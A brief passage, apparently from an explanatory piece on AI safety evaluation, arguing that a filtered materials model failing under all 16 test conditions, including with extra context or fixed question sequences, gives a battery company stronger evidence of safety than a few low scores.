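The result for a filtered materials model would be especially useful to the company with the battery laboratory. If the model failed alone but succeeded once it had a map of the office, its safety would depend on never getting that information from a document or a helpful technician. If it failed under all 16 conditions, even with a fixed sequence of questions, the company would have much better evidence of safety than four low scores could provide.
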